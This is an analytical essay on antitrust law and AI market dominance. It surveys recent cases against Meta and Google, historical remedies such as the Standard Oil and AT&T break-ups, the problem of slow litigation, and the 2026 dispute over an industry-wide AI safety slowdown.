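The FTC counted only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and the much smaller MeWe as competitors. But people had started using Meta's apps mainly to watch AI-selected short videos from strangers, much as they did on TikTok and YouTube. On appeal, Meta says friends' posts make up less than 15 percent of Facebook's feed and 5 percent of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026).

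Boasberg also considered what people did when they lost access to an app. Kellogg Hansen (2025), a law firm that represented Meta, lists field experiments, service outages and India's ban on TikTok among the evidence that users moved between the four large apps. Once he counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors, Boasberg found that Meta had no monopoly. The FTC has asked an appeals court to revive the case.

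The leading firm might escape in the same way. It performs a billion of the 1.11 billion claims checks that insurers buy from other companies. Suppose that during a lawsuit insurers start using general-purpose AI to check another 1.2 billion claims themselves. If the court counts those checks, the firm's share drops from 90 percent to 43 percent, even if its own sales and price have not changed. Counting them would be sensible if an in-house check cost $5, because the firm could not keep charging $9 for long. If an in-house check cost $9.50, counting them would repeat the Cellophane fallacy, since they would look like good substitutes only because the firm's price was already so high.

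### Fitting the remedy to the violation

Once a government proves a violation, a judge can ban the conduct and similar conduct, take away advantages the monopolist gained from the violation and impose new duties, as both Kollar-Kotelly and Mehta did. But the purpose must be to undo the effects of the violation. A judge may not punish the firm, help a chosen competitor or try to create as much competition as possible.

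In Google's other monopoly case, about the software that places advertisements on websites, Judge Leonie Brinkema also refused to break up the business and ordered changes in Google's conduct, as Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz* reports. Vaheesan (2026) objects in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that both judges found serious violations and then left Google with its "dangerous competitive weapons". Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government.

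Vaheesan has some support in the case law. In 1961 the Supreme Court said that once the government has proved a violation, courts should resolve all doubts about the remedy in its favour. Mehta followed that rule when he settled the wording of the final judgment. But he treated uncertainty about the harm a payment ban would do to phone makers and browsers as a reason not to impose one, relying on a 2021 Supreme Court decision that urged judges to be cautious. A judge who gave more weight to the 1961 rule could have banned the payments on the same evidence.

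Even that judge would have needed to find a violation first. The leading firm has signed no exclusive contracts, misled no developers and bought no rivals, so a case against it would fail at the first step of the Microsoft test. An American court could not order it to cut its price, share its model or split up.

Suppose the firm signed the contracts described earlier, which gave insurers a price of $8.50 if they bought from nobody else for five years. With those contracts covering 70 percent of the market, the firm would probably lose in court, and the judge would end the exclusivity. The judge might also make the firm share the corrected claims it had collected under the contracts, since that data resembles Google's records of searches and clicks. In the earlier example, sharing them could cut a newcomer's errors from 4 to 2.25 in every 1,000 claims.

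But the firm would probably keep the model, because its engineers built it and the contracts did not create its cost advantage. If no other company could check a claim for less than $10 before the ruling, none could afterwards, and the firm could go back to charging everyone $9.

### What the firm might do when a rival appears

The firm has little reason to exclude rivals while it is far ahead. Microsoft's worst conduct came after Navigator and Java had become threats, and the firm would face a similar temptation if a rival developed equally good AI.

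In the earlier break-up example, two companies that each served half the customers had costs of $6 a task. If competition with an equal rival brought the price down to $6.50, the firm would sell 500 million tasks and earn $250 million a year instead of $5 billion. The exclusive contracts would cost it only about $390 million a year in discounts, and might keep the rival too small to survive.

The AI firm could also copy what firms did in the other cases. It could pay the makers of insurers' claims software to offer only its AI, as Google paid phone makers, or forbid application companies to use a competitor's model alongside its own. Making its system incompatible with other companies' software would be legally safer, because the Microsoft judges allowed incompatibility that came with a better product. Buying the rival would be simplest, but regulators can try to block a purchase before it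 happens. At that stage, they do not have to prove that a monopoly still exists years later, as the FTC had to in its case against Meta.

A ban that only ends the contracts would not deter the firm much. With the contracts, the firm would earn about $4.6 billion a year instead of $250 million, so five years of exclusion would be worth roughly $22 billion. Lawsuits by customers are a bigger threat, because American law lets them recover three times their losses. If insurers proved that the price would have been $6.50 without the contracts, they could recover about $32 billion. The firm would then expect to profit from the contracts only if it thought the insurers had less than about a 70 percent chance of winning the full amount. Proving what the price would have been is much harder than showing that the contracts were capable of protecting the monopoly.

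## What past remedies did to prices and innovation

A court order ending the leading firm's exclusive contracts would probably leave its AI model and cost advantage intact. Supporters and opponents of going further, by splitting such a firm or making it share its technology, often argue from history. In *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (2001), the economist Robert Crandall examined nine cases and found very little evidence that break-ups had increased competition, raised output or lowered prices. The one exception was AT&T, where he thought a simple regulatory rule would have worked just as well. In *Injunctive Relief in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (2004), he examined milder remedies, rules on firms' conduct, from ten cases. He concluded that some had cost money without achieving anything and others had probably hurt consumers.

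Other economists have since counted patents and reached more favourable conclusions. Both kinds of study could be right, because a patent shows that someone disclosed a new invention but not that customers benefited from it.

### Standard Oil

By 1880 John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil had at least 80 percent of America's refining capacity. In 1911 the Supreme Court ordered it to split into 34 companies. The order separated several pipeline companies from the refineries and divided refining and sales mostly by region. Texaco, Gulf and others had grown up around new oilfields, so Standard's share of refining had fallen below 70 percent by 1911, as the Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* stresses.

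The price evidence is hard to interpret. Kerosene, the main product at first, fell from 30 cents a gallon in 1870 to about 6 cents two decades later, according to an account published by Bowdoin College. Standard's defenders credit the company, but a federal agency that studied the industry in 1907 found that the margin between crude and refined oil prices had fallen most between 1866 and 1872, before Standard had much influence.

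After the break-up of Standard Oil, the price of gasoline rose from 9.5 cents a gallon in October 1911 to 17 cents in January 1913. This is weak evidence against the break-up, because American factories made 43,000 passenger cars in 1907 and 356,000 in 1912, and refiners could hardly keep up with demand.

There is good reason to doubt that the break-up lowered prices, though. Standard's shareholders received shares in all the new companies, so the same people owned the supposed competitors. The companies also tended to stay out of one another's territories. According to Project DISCO, a technology industry blog, the FTC later had to propose further remedies, including a law against common ownership.

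Rockefeller's fortune grew from about $300 million in 1911 to more than $900 million by the end of 1913. *Titan Agonistes* (Reksulak and colleagues, 2004) tests several explanations for this increase and finds none convincing. It also finds no unusual returns for Standard Oil's shareholders around the main events of the case, which suggests investors did not expect the break-up to cost them much.

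The evidence on innovation is more favorable to the break-up. *Standard Oil as a Technological Innovator* (Scherer, 2011) uses counts of refining patents from 1850 to 1929. Patenting grew fastest before Standard existed, stagnated during its dominance even as the industry expanded rapidly, and grew again after the 1911 break-up. Standard's companies received at most 12 percent of the 443 refining patents issued between 1875 and 1899. Its lawyers boasted most about a process for removing sulphur from Ohio oil, but Herman Frasch had invented the basic process on his own in Canada before Standard bought his company and spent about $200,000 perfecting it.

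Standard also nearly missed the most important refining invention of the period. Around 1909 William Burton, head of production at its Indiana subsidiary, found a way to get much more gasoline from a barrel of crude oil by "cracking" its heavier parts with heat. Headquarters in New York refused to spend $1 million on the process because it seemed too risky. The subsidiary went ahead once it became independent, and between 1913 and 1920 refiners used the process to make 91 million barrels of gasoline. Headquarters might have approved the project later, as more people bought cars, but until the break-up it could block the project on its own.

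Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, also estimated that the 1911 break-up of Standard Oil increased patents in oil-related technologies by 14.9 percent compared with similar technologies. Early patent records rarely named the owner, so the researchers counted a technology as oil-related if the word "oil" appeared in the title or owner's name of a patent from 1931 to 1940. This method favours fields in which oil research grew after the break-up, whatever the cause, so the estimate is probably too high.

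### The 1956 Bell decree

AT&T's telephone business, known as the Bell System, included local telephone companies, the equipment maker Western Electric and the research centre Bell Labs. In 1949 the government sued to separate Western Electric from the rest. The Defense Department wanted to keep Bell intact because it relied on Bell Labs for military research. In January 1956 the government and AT&T settled without a break-up.

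Under the settlement, Bell had to license its 7,820 existing patents, 1.3 percent of all unexpired American patents, without royalties. It had previously charged between 1 and 6 percent of a product's sales price. Bell could charge reasonable royalties on later patents. It also had to stay out of every industry except telecommunications.

In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) measured the effect by counting how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's old ones. They matched 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 patents from other owners that had the same year, technology class and number of citations before 1949. The two groups received citations at nearly the same rate until 1954 but diverged in 1955, when the terms of the settlement were already becoming clear.

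| | Yearly citations per patent, 1949–54 | Yearly citations per patent, 1955–60 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched patents | 0.183 | 0.119 | −0.064 |
| Bell patents | 0.179 | 0.135 | −0.044 |

Both groups of patents received fewer citations as they aged, but annual citations to Bell's fell by 0.020 less. If citations to Bell's patents had fallen as much as the other group's, they would have averaged 0.115 a year, so the decree increased follow-on invention by 0.020 / 0.115, or about 17 percent. Citations from young, small companies and individual inventors rose by 32 percent, while those from everyone else rose by only 6 percent. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore later said the antitrust suit had allowed America's independent semiconductor industry to get started.

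Another possible explanation is that electronics was booming and Bell happened to own the best patents. Watzinger and colleagues checked this with four large companies, including General Electric and RCA, that already shared patents with Bell and so gained nothing from the free licences. These companies did not cite Bell's patents any more than before. The check is useful but not decisive, because even large companies that did benefit barely increased their citations.

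The decree was meant to open the market for telephone equipment, but almost all the extra invention happened in other fields, such as measuring instruments and cars. In the version of their study published in 2020, Watzinger and colleagues also found a lasting increase only outside telecommunications. Bell's local companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect other manufacturers' telephones. A witness told Congress that the right to use a patent was useless with "no market in which you can sell the product".

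Bell kept investing in research. Regulators based its telephone prices on its costs, so it could recover its research spending from customers even after losing royalties. Bell produced slightly fewer follow-on inventions, but the increase from everyone else was larger.

### The break-up of AT&T

The government sued AT&T again in 1974, this time over long-distance calls as well as equipment. William Baxter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division from 1981, believed regulation gave AT&T a motive to exclude rivals. State regulators limited what its local companies could earn, but AT&T could use its control of the local lines to win more profitable business elsewhere. His solution was to put the regulated monopoly under separate ownership.

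AT&T settled its antitrust case in January 1982. Two years later its local telephone companies became seven independent regional companies, which had to connect every long-distance company on equal terms and could not make equipment. AT&T kept long distance, Western Electric and most of Bell Labs. Western Electric's share of the local companies' equipment purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986, and the number of American telephone equipment makers rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987.

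Watzinger and Schnitzer measured the effect on innovation by comparing technologies in which Bell had received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974 with closely related technologies in which it had not. The two groups followed similar trends until the settlement. From 1982 to 1990, American inventors' patents in Bell's technologies were 19 percent higher than expected from the comparison group, with a margin of error from 7 to 31 percent. The increase amounted to about 1,065 extra patents a year. Companies that already held patents accounted for 63 percent of it, and most of these companies had worked in the same fields.

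At about the same time, software became easier to patent, regulators loosened the rules on data services, and a new appeals court for patent cases may have encouraged companies to file more. Leaving out software and data patents reduces the estimate only to 16 percent. Research spending by telecommunications companies outside the Bell System also rose, from about 4 percent of sales to 6 percent in 1983, so they were not just patenting more of what they already did.

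A worldwide boom in telecommunications is harder to rule out, because foreign inventors also took out more American patents in Bell's technologies. The break-up may have encouraged them by giving them access to American customers, but a boom would also have led them to patent more.

Many people had feared that the break-up of AT&T would harm Bell Labs. AT&T and the regional companies together filed about 107 fewer patents a year than Watzinger and Schnitzer would have expected without the break-up, a fall of 24 percent. Their benchmark was a weighted mix of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, in which IBM counted for almost half. The government dropped its case against IBM on the day AT&T settled, which may have led IBM to patent more and so exaggerated Bell's decline. The number of Bell patents among the most cited tenth in their field rose by about 16 a year.

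However, the study ends in 1990. AT&T moved most of Bell Labs into a new company, Lucent, in 1996, and the labs shrank severely after the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s. Competition had taken away the secure income that once paid for basic research, but the crash and AT&T's management also contributed to the decline.

Long-distance prices fell substantially after AT&T's break-up, and the company's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 percent in 1984 to 55 percent in 1994. But regulators were also cutting the fees that long-distance companies paid to use local lines, and recovering the money through a fixed monthly charge on every telephone customer. William Taylor and Lester Taylor calculated in 1993 that the lower fees could explain the whole fall in AT&T's long-distance prices. Customers who made few long-distance calls could easily have ended up paying more.

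Crandall's claim that a simple rule would have been enough is also plausible for prices. Canada opened its long-distance market in 1992 without breaking up its telephone companies, and prices fell there too. Watzinger and Schnitzer reply that American regulators had tried other remedies for decades before the break-up, including the free patents of 1956. But the 1982 settlement imposed both equal access and a change of ownership, so their 19 percent estimate combines the two effects and doesn't show how much equal access would have achieved alone.

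### IBM and the price of software

IBM, which had about 70 percent of the computer market, used to include software and technical help in the price of its machines. In June 1969 it announced that it would charge separately for many of these products and services. Lina Khan has cited this change as a precedent for AI and says it created "trillions of dollars of growth" (Bove, 2023, *Lina Khan says that decades-old lessons from IBM could guide the way*).

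The threat of a lawsuit explains the change better than the cost of fighting one. The Justice Department had been investigating IBM since 1967, and IBM's lawyers worried that a court would treat the free software as illegal tying. Watts Humphrey, a senior IBM software manager at the time, later described their advice as a major reason for the change. Bove attributes it partly to the rising legal costs of a government lawsuit with nearly 1,000 witnesses. That cannot be right, because the government had sued only five months before the change and the trial did not begin until 1975.

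IBM also had commercial reasons for the change. Software was becoming expensive to write, and experienced customers did not all want the same amount of help. Franklin Fisher, IBM's main economic witness, emphasised such reasons. The lawsuit probably affected the timing, but IBM might well have made the change within a few years anyway.

The size of the benefit is just as uncertain. Independent companies were already selling software for IBM machines, and would have found more customers as computers spread. IBM also kept its basic operating software free. No comparable company kept bundling, so there is no control group like the matched patents in the Bell study. Khan's trillions include decades of software industry growth that had many other causes.

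### Line sharing after 1996

The Telecommunications Act of 1996, the law behind the Trinko case, required local telephone companies to give competitors access to their networks. In 1999 the Federal Communications Commission added a rule called line sharing to that requirement. DSL technology lets a copper telephone wire carry calls at low frequencies and internet data at high ones. Under the rule, a competitor could lease just the high frequencies and sell internet service to a household that kept its telephone company for calls.

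This was a good test of compelled access, because cable companies also sold internet service but did not have to share their networks. An appeals court rejected the rule in 2002, partly because the commission had ignored competition from cable. In 2003 the commission decided to phase the rule out over three years.

Thomas Hazlett and Anil Caliskan compared DSL and cable internet in 2008. DSL had grown more slowly than cable while the telephone companies had to share their lines, but sped up afterwards. By the end of 2006 it had about 65 percent more subscribers than its earlier trend implied. Hazlett and Caliskan concluded that sharing had discouraged the telephone companies from investing in and promoting DSL. But a straight-line trend is a poor forecast for a new product, DSL was also becoming cheaper to provide, and subscriptions don't directly measure investment.

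Studies disagree about how access rules affect investment. Robert Willig and three colleagues found in 2002 that a 1 percent cut in the price of access went with 2.1 to 2.9 percent more investment by the local telephone companies, perhaps because competition forced them to improve. AT&T, which by then was leasing local lines from those companies, paid for the study. Michał Grajek and Lars-Hendrik Röller later examined more than 70 telecommunications companies in 20 European countries and found that stricter access rules reduced investment by the established companies. The European study deserves more weight because it covers ten years and many sets of rules, although governments may have regulated most strictly where investment was already weak.

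Access did attract competitors, but many of them depended on it. In 2004, after another court decision against the sharing rules, AT&T stopped seeking new residential customers for local service. The next year, one of the regional companies created by the break-up bought AT&T. Britain kept its sharing rules. Mattia Nardotto, Tommaso Valletti and Frank Verboven found that competitors using leased lines there raised broadband speeds but did little to increase the number of customers in the long run.

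McNish calls the results of such attempts to separate competitive services from natural monopolies "not inspiring". That is reasonable for line sharing but too harsh for the AT&T break-up, at least if the patent estimates are roughly right.

### What carries over to AI

AT&T's rivals already had equipment to sell but could not reach customers without Bell's local lines. The insurers that buy from the leading AI firm are free to buy from its rivals, but no rival can match its AI. Giving rivals access to customers would therefore achieve much less than it did in 1984. The AT&T case is a better precedent for a company that controls something AI developers need to reach users, such as a phone's operating system, or scarce computing power. Data centres and chips, like telephone networks, are expensive, slow to build and limited in capacity.

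The leading firm's competitors lack its technology, so the 1956 decree is closer to what would help them. They would have an advantage over the telephone equipment makers of 1956, because the insurers would be free to buy from them. But a patent has to describe the invention, so Bell's competitors could already read about its technology and mainly needed permission to use it. AI developers keep many of their training methods secret, so a court would have to make the leading firm hand over its model or explain how it built it. Explanation seems to have mattered even in 1956, since foreign companies could use Bell's patents without charge but received no technical help, and their citations rose less.

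The pace of AI is another obstacle. The decree freed Bell's old patents but let it charge for new ones, which preserved most of its reason to keep inventing. The patents in the study had about four years left on average, and their extra citations disappeared around when the patents expired. If the cost of matching a model keeps falling 13-fold annually, the model might lose most of its value in one year. An order to share only existing models would then soon be useless. An order that also covered future models would help competitors for longer but would discourage the firm from training them, which was the critics' complaint about line sharing.

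The firm would also have less protection than Bell did. If it had to license its technology for free, no regulator would guarantee that insurers covered its research costs. Bell's steady research after 1956 is therefore poor evidence that an AI developer would keep investing, unless the government also regulated its prices.

Burton's cracking process is probably the part of the Standard Oil story most relevant to AI. AI researchers disagree about which methods will work next, so splitting a developer would give a rejected idea a second chance. But each successor would have fewer chips to try it with, whereas one regional company could afford Burton's $1 million project.

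The Standard Oil breakup also shows the danger of leaving the pieces of a firm with the same owners. Suppose a court split the leading firm into two companies, each with costs of $6 a task, and gave the same investors equal shares in both. At $9 a task, the two would earn $3 billion a year between them, and their owners, like the Sanders fund, would have no reason to want a price war. An order to sell one company to different investors would remove that problem, and a court could check compliance much more easily than it could check whether two companies with the same owners were really competing.

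## Whether governments could act in time

The break-up of AT&T took effect more than nine years after the government sued. If a case against the leading AI firm took that long, the judge might be ruling on AI that nobody used anymore. A government might also choose not to use a suitable tool because it fears foreign competitors or depends on the firm.

### Five-year cases

| Case | Began | Outcome | Time taken |
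|---|---|---|---|
| United States v. IBM | January 1969 | Government dropped the case, January 1982 | 13 years |
| United States v. AT&T | November 1974 | Break-up, January 1984 | 9 years |
| United States v. Microsoft | May 1998 | Rules on conduct, November 2002 | 4.5 years |
| European Commission's Google Shopping case | November 2010 | Fine and order to change conduct, June 2017 | 6.5 years |
| United States v. Google (search) | October 2020 | Rules on conduct and data sharing, December 2025 | 5 years |
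| FTC v. Meta | December 2020 | FTC lost, November 2025 | 5 years |

Appeals can add years to a case. Google fought the Shopping decision until September 2024, and the appeals in the American search case continue. Caffarra (2024) complained in *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies* that European cases against the big technology companies "have taken forever", and doubted that new rules could break up the companies' power over AI in time.

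AI improves much faster than antitrust cases proceed. In the five months between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.2, the record on Epoch AI's index rose twice. At that rate, about two dozen new records would be set during a five-year case. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites METR's finding that the length of software task an AI can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months. If that continued for five years, an AI that could do an hour's work when the government sued could do about 16 years' work by the judgment. That is a long way to extrapolate, but even at half the speed, the AI could do about a month's work by then.

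Some court orders stay useful longer than an order to share one particular model. A ban on exclusive contracts applies to next year's model as well as this year's, and so does a duty to sell access to whichever model the firm uses itself.

A slow case also matters less if a rival catches up in the meantime. The main danger is that the firm illegally excludes its rivals, and they run out of money or lose their researchers before the judge rules.

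### Interim measures

An interim measure is a temporary order that an authority or court makes before deciding whether a firm broke the law. The European Commission can issue one if the firm appears at first sight to have broken the rules and waiting could do serious and irreparable damage to competition. It ordered Meta to reopen WhatsApp to other AI assistants just under eight months after Meta changed its terms. Italy's order took ten weeks. In 2019 the Commission ordered the chip company Broadcom to suspend parts of its contracts less than four months after opening a case.

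American judges can issue preliminary injunctions, but the government generally has to show that it is likely to win. In December 1997 a judge ordered Microsoft to stop requiring computer manufacturers to take its browser with Windows 95. An appeals court reversed the order six months later, partly because the judge had not given Microsoft proper notice.

If the leading firm's exclusive contracts kept out a rival with equally good AI, insurers would overpay by about $2.1 billion a year. An order suspending the contracts after eight months instead of five years would save insurers roughly $9 billion, and the rival might still be in business at the end of the five years. If no such rival existed, the order would only cost insurers their discount, about $390 million a year. On these figures, the order is worth making if there is more than about a one-in-six chance that the contracts are keeping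 a rival out, but judges ask for considerably more certainty.

But an interim measure requires a probable violation, and the leading firm has committed none. Interim measures also preserve the status quo, so no judge would use one to split up a company temporarily.

Governments can act faster by doing the slow work in advance. Merger review works this way, because companies must report large deals and wait for clearance. Britain's regime for digital companies and the EU's Digital Markets Act also let regulators act without a full trial. A legislature could go further and write the trigger into law. For example, a price cap could start automatically if no other company had come within $2 of the leading firm's cost per task for five years. The firm's lawyers could then contest how cost was measured, but not whether the government should act.

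### Models that outsiders have not seen

Officials also need to know how far ahead the firm is, but it may not have released its best model. While Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, anyone who compared only generally available models would have underestimated the company's lead in hacking ability.

A court could also err by breaking up a monopoly that was about to end by itself. For example, one of the leading firm's rivals might have an unreleased model that could check a claim for $5, and a court that looked only at products on the market would miss it.

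The Justice Department can make companies hand over confidential documents before it sues, and the FTC used a similar power to study the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. That study took a year, and a model's test results are mostly out of date after that long. The regular reports that Slawson proposes would be quicker, particularly if developers had to file them within a month of finishing each training run.

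The regulator would also need people who could interpret the results. Law360's *'Experience Drain' Leaves FTC, DOJ Staffers More Hesitant* describes a loss of experienced staff at both American antitrust agencies. Before he left, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said that applicants no longer needed the strong record it used to require, which he presented as good news for young lawyers. Those new hires would face some of the best-paid lawyers and engineers in the country.

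### The national champion argument

Even a government that knew exactly how far ahead the firm was might hesitate to weaken it. Caffarra portrays technology executives as warning that standing in their way means "handing the primacy to China". She admits she is caricaturing them a little, but the argument deserves an answer.

The objection that a breakup would let a foreign rival overtake the firm is strongest against a horizontal split, which would divide the firm into competing successors. Suppose a Chinese developer is four months behind the leading firm, and a split leaves each of two successors with half the chips. A training run that now takes three months would take each successor at least six. After two generations of models, both successors would have lost at least six months and the Chinese developer would be ahead, unless competition had given them better ideas in the meantime.

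The argument is much weaker against other tools. Ending exclusive contracts wouldn't take away any of the firm's chips. A price cap wouldn't either, although it would leave the firm with less money to buy more. Making the firm share its model weights would be riskier, because a foreign developer might obtain a copy.

The usual argument against protecting a national champion is that competition at home produced the country's lead. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but Google did not release a chatbot until ChatGPT had become a threat. If the American government had protected Google as its champion, the country might have moved more slowly. The economists Mariko Sakakibara and Michael Porter found in 2001 that Japanese industries with fiercer domestic rivalry, measured by how much market shares moved around, tended to win more of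 the world's exports. Both examples count against protecting a champion from domestic rivals, though the Japanese finding is only a correlation and OpenAI needed a great deal of money from Microsoft, another large incumbent.

Antitrust tools are less helpful once one firm is far ahead. By then the government has no close domestic rival to protect, so it would have to decide whether a remedy would create one or only slow the leader down.

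A regulator outside national governments can reject the argument that companies must merge to compete with a foreign rival. In 2019 France and Germany wanted their train makers, Alstom and Siemens, to merge so that they could compete with a larger Chinese company. The European Commission blocked the deal because it expected higher prices and saw little prospect of Chinese competition in Europe soon.

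### Capture and dependence

Regulatory capture means that an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, turned down all 79 would-be airlines.

Critics have repeatedly accused Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. When Amodei proposed mandatory testing of advanced AI in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would make the same accusation. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei later answered that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies down.

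Whether safety regulation favors the leading firm depends on the rule. Suppose every developer has to pay $100 million a year for safety audits. The leading firm, with a billion tasks a year, would pay 10 cents a task, while a newcomer with 100 million tasks would pay a dollar. Exempting small developers would remove that disadvantage, at least until the newcomer outgrew the exemption. A critic who suspects regulatory capture should therefore look at who pays, whatever the company's motives are.

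A government that relies on a firm has reasons to go easy on it. The Defense Department helped keep the Bell System together in the 1950s. In 1981 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, asked the Justice Department to drop its second case against the company because he thought national defence needed a single telephone network, but William Baxter, the department's antitrust chief, carried on and won the break-up. A government can avoid this problem by buying from several companies, as the Defense Department did in July 2025 when it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It could not do that if only one company's AI were good enough.

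Carvalho describes a more extreme outcome, which he considers a tail risk. Competing governments exempt AI companies from ordinary laws, then absorb them into their security services. The companies become powerful enough to punish a country by cutting off its AI, much as a union can call a national strike. Antitrust agencies would have little chance of restraining such a company, so they would have to act well before then.

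Enforcement also depends on who controls the agency. Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* reports that Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward took direct charge of the Antitrust Division without a formal announcement. He later said it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leaders simply to defer to unelected officials, according to Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*. Voters can hold political leaders responsible, but political control also means that a firm with friends in the White House has fewer people to persuade, while other firms have reason to fear politically motivated cases.

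### Racing and concentrated power

Some people would leave a dominant AI firm alone for the sake of safety. A developer with a six-month lead can spend months testing a model and still release it first, which a developer with a two-week lead can't do. In a mathematical model of an AI race published in 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that developers can take fewer precautions when they have more competitors or know how close those competitors are. The second finding is a reason for regulators to keep the test results they collect confidential.

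The drawback of having a single firm is that a few people control the technology. Nobody else can offer a safer product or check the firm's claims against a comparable model. The firm's lead gives it time for testing but doesn't force it to do any. Europe's top antitrust enforcer favors competition, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

Suppose a developer that isn't racing has a 2 percent chance of accidentally causing a catastrophe, and four developers in a race have a 4 percent chance each. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the four causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15 percent. One firm is then safer than four, unless having only one raises the chance of a catastrophic abuse of power by more than about 13 percentage points. Nobody knows the real numbers, and people who disagree about whether to break up such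 a firm often disagree about them.

A horizontal split adds a competitor to the AI race, but a price cap or a profits tax leaves one developer at the frontier, with less money and nearly as much power over the technology as before.

### The dispute over a coordinated slowdown

Several developers could also avoid racing by agreeing to slow down together, but that would raise a legal problem under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. The leading firm's problem falls under Section 2, which covers monopolization by a single firm. Section 1 does not apply to a developer that pauses on its own, because it has made no agreement. However, its competitors may overtake it. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking every developer to pause its largest training runs for six months, but no developer did.

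Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output. A joint pause looks rather like an agreement of that kind. Felstead points out that the features needed to make a pause work, such as firm commitments and inspections, would also prove that an agreement existed. Safety might not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they could ban competitive bidding because it endangered the public.

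On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down together and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Fortune, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported his proposals the same day. Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. OpenAI nevertheless asked members of Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would be legal (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*). Senators had already sought a narrow antitrust exemption through the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

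President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety rules and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to slow down voluntarily and ask for nothing in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He wrote that insisting on their own rules would be "just another bid for regulatory capture" (quoted in The Patriot Post, 2026, *Against AI Regulatory Capture*).

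The Trump administration's best-known reply is in the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business slang, a moat is whatever protects a company from competitors. According to the article, companies had asked for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, much more than Amodei's waiver for conversations. Agreeing when to release a model limits what companies sell, while comparing test results need not.

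Critics of corporate power also objected to the request. In October, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it "a ruse" and proposed a different way to structure safety talks. Hanley works for the Open Markets Institute.

On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California (*Buist v. Anthropic*). They say the companies agreed to slow AI development and so made paid subscriptions less valuable. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. It also cites a July statement in which senior employees described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to the writer Amee Vanderpool.

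Those statements are fairly weak evidence of an agreement, because several executives can welcome an idea without committing their companies to it. The subscribers must also show that they lost something, and within two months of the lawsuit, Anthropic and OpenAI had both released better models. The subscribers do not object to the companies asking the government for rules or an exemption. American law generally protects such requests, even when competitors make them together.

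Most antitrust specialists seem to oppose an exemption but see value in official guidance. That was the majority view among experts who answered anonymously for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. One option is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks developers already have more room to cooperate than the argument over a waiver suggests. Guidance need not be slow, since in March 2020 the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer requests about Covid-19 projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

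Whether a slowdown would protect the leading firm from competition depends on who has to stop. Suppose a rival is 18 months from matching the firm, and every developer agrees to stop training for a year. The firm would keep its $9 price for an extra year. If competition would have brought the price down to $6.50, insurers would pay $2.5 billion more. If only training of the most capable models had to stop, the rival could keep working while the firm paused, and the monopoly would end sooner.

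Felstead prefers a law that makes developers stop when their models reach specified dangerous capabilities. Companies that obey such a law are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem disappears. The law would also bind a firm too far ahead to need an agreement with anyone.
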